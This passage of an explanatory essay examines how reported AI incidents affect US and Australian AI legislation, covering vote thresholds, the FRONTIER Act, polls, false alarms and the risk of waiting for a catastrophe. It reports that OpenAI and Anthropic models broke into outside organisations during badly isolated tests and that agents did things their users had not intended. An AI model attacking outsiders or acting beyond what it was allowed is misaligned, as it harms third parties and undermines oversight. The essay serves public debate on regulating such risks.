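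Republicans then lost both chambers. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans even if they all vote together. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects many proposals to fail because of these thresholds and disagreements among Democrats. It considers children's online safety and controls on chip exports the most likely subjects for a law, and neither is a response to the break-ins.

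The majority can also hold hearings and demand documents, neither of which requires the president's signature. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to find out quickly what went wrong after an incident and advise Congress on how to respond.

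Several of the main bills are older than the break-ins. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-ins may still have changed the bill. Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, was reworking it in November to expand incident reporting, though her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

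Polls show widespread concern about AI but not what caused it. In September, after the Hugging Face breach, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, but one poll taken afterwards cannot show how many people the breach persuaded. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

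By early December legislators still had not agreed on a bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the sense of urgency had grown that week because of hearings about the chipmaker Nvidia. If Congress does pass an AI law in 2027, those hearings may have helped as much as any accident or test.

### When incidents repeat

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did something their users had not intended. A long series of such incidents could weaken resistance to regulation, or people could get used to them.

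It would be reasonable for an official to lose some interest in a break-in she expected, since, like an expected test result, it should barely change her estimate of the danger. But she would be wrong to stop caring about harm that continues, or to treat each minor incident as a sign that all incidents will be minor, much as the Challenger engineers treated each successful flight as a sign that later flights would be safe.

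How far an accident persuades people also depends on what they blame for it. OpenAI stressed that the conditions of the Hugging Face test did not reflect its normal operations, and Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental. Someone who accepts this explanation will want companies to isolate their tests better, but may see no reason to restrict the models. The explanation is partly right, since better isolation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the models still attacked outsiders without being told to. Somewhat reassuringly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that today's systems do not seem to break rules to pursue any long-term goal beyond their current task.

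Incidents at several companies are harder to blame on one company's mistakes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem lies in how the whole industry trains and tests its models, and an 80% chance that OpenAI was careless. She thinks a second company would have a 60% chance of similar break-ins if the problem is industry-wide, but only a 10% chance if OpenAI was careless. Learning of such break-ins at another company should then raise her estimate of an industry-wide problem from 20% to 60%.

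At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A hundredth notice from OpenAI would add little by comparison, because many of OpenAI's incidents probably have the same few causes.

False alarms make later warnings less persuasive. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics still bring up the episode when a company calls its new model dangerous. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, which suggests that lost credibility can do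 harm.

With AI it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. If banks and hospitals repair their systems because of what Mythos Preview can do, and no wave of attacks follows, some people will conclude that the danger was never real. Accidents are more persuasive in this respect, since nobody can deny that the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

### The danger of waiting for an accident

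A government that relies on accidents for evidence has to let some happen, and the first severe one may be the harm that regulation was supposed to prevent. Wiblin thinks that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach. His examples include an incident that interrupts services people use every day, an attack that disables critical infrastructure, and a pandemic caused by AI.

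Suppose each serious incident has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe and a 90% chance of being a survivable warning. A government that is persuaded to act by the first incident has run a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it takes three incidents to persuade it, the risk rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The true figures are unknown and differ between dangers. Hacking incidents vary in size, so a government may well see several small ones before a catastrophe, whereas an engineered pandemic might come without any smaller accident first.

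A supporter of waiting can answer that laws based on imagined accidents often address the wrong problem. Before the summer, few legislators would have thought to regulate how a company isolates its own tests. Real incidents exposed that weakness and did fairly little harm. This is a good reason to learn from small accidents, but it does not help when the first accident would be large.

Wiblin expects that politicians writing laws just after a disaster will face an angry public and simple slogans, and that many will know little about the subject. He advises people who want regulation to draft careful bills now. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* is more concerned with what a president might do with a broad power to shut models down. It calls for a clear threshold for government action, and discusses a draft by Anthropic that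 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither break-in did close to that much harm, so officials who wanted to act before such a catastrophe would have to judge from tests and smaller incidents whether a model could cause one.

Small accidents are most useful when news of them spreads. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington at night and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots of any airline could report such near misses. Australia's planned reporting duty and several of the bills in Congress would create something similar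 for AI companies, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. But OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and a deadline for companies would not have shortened that delay.
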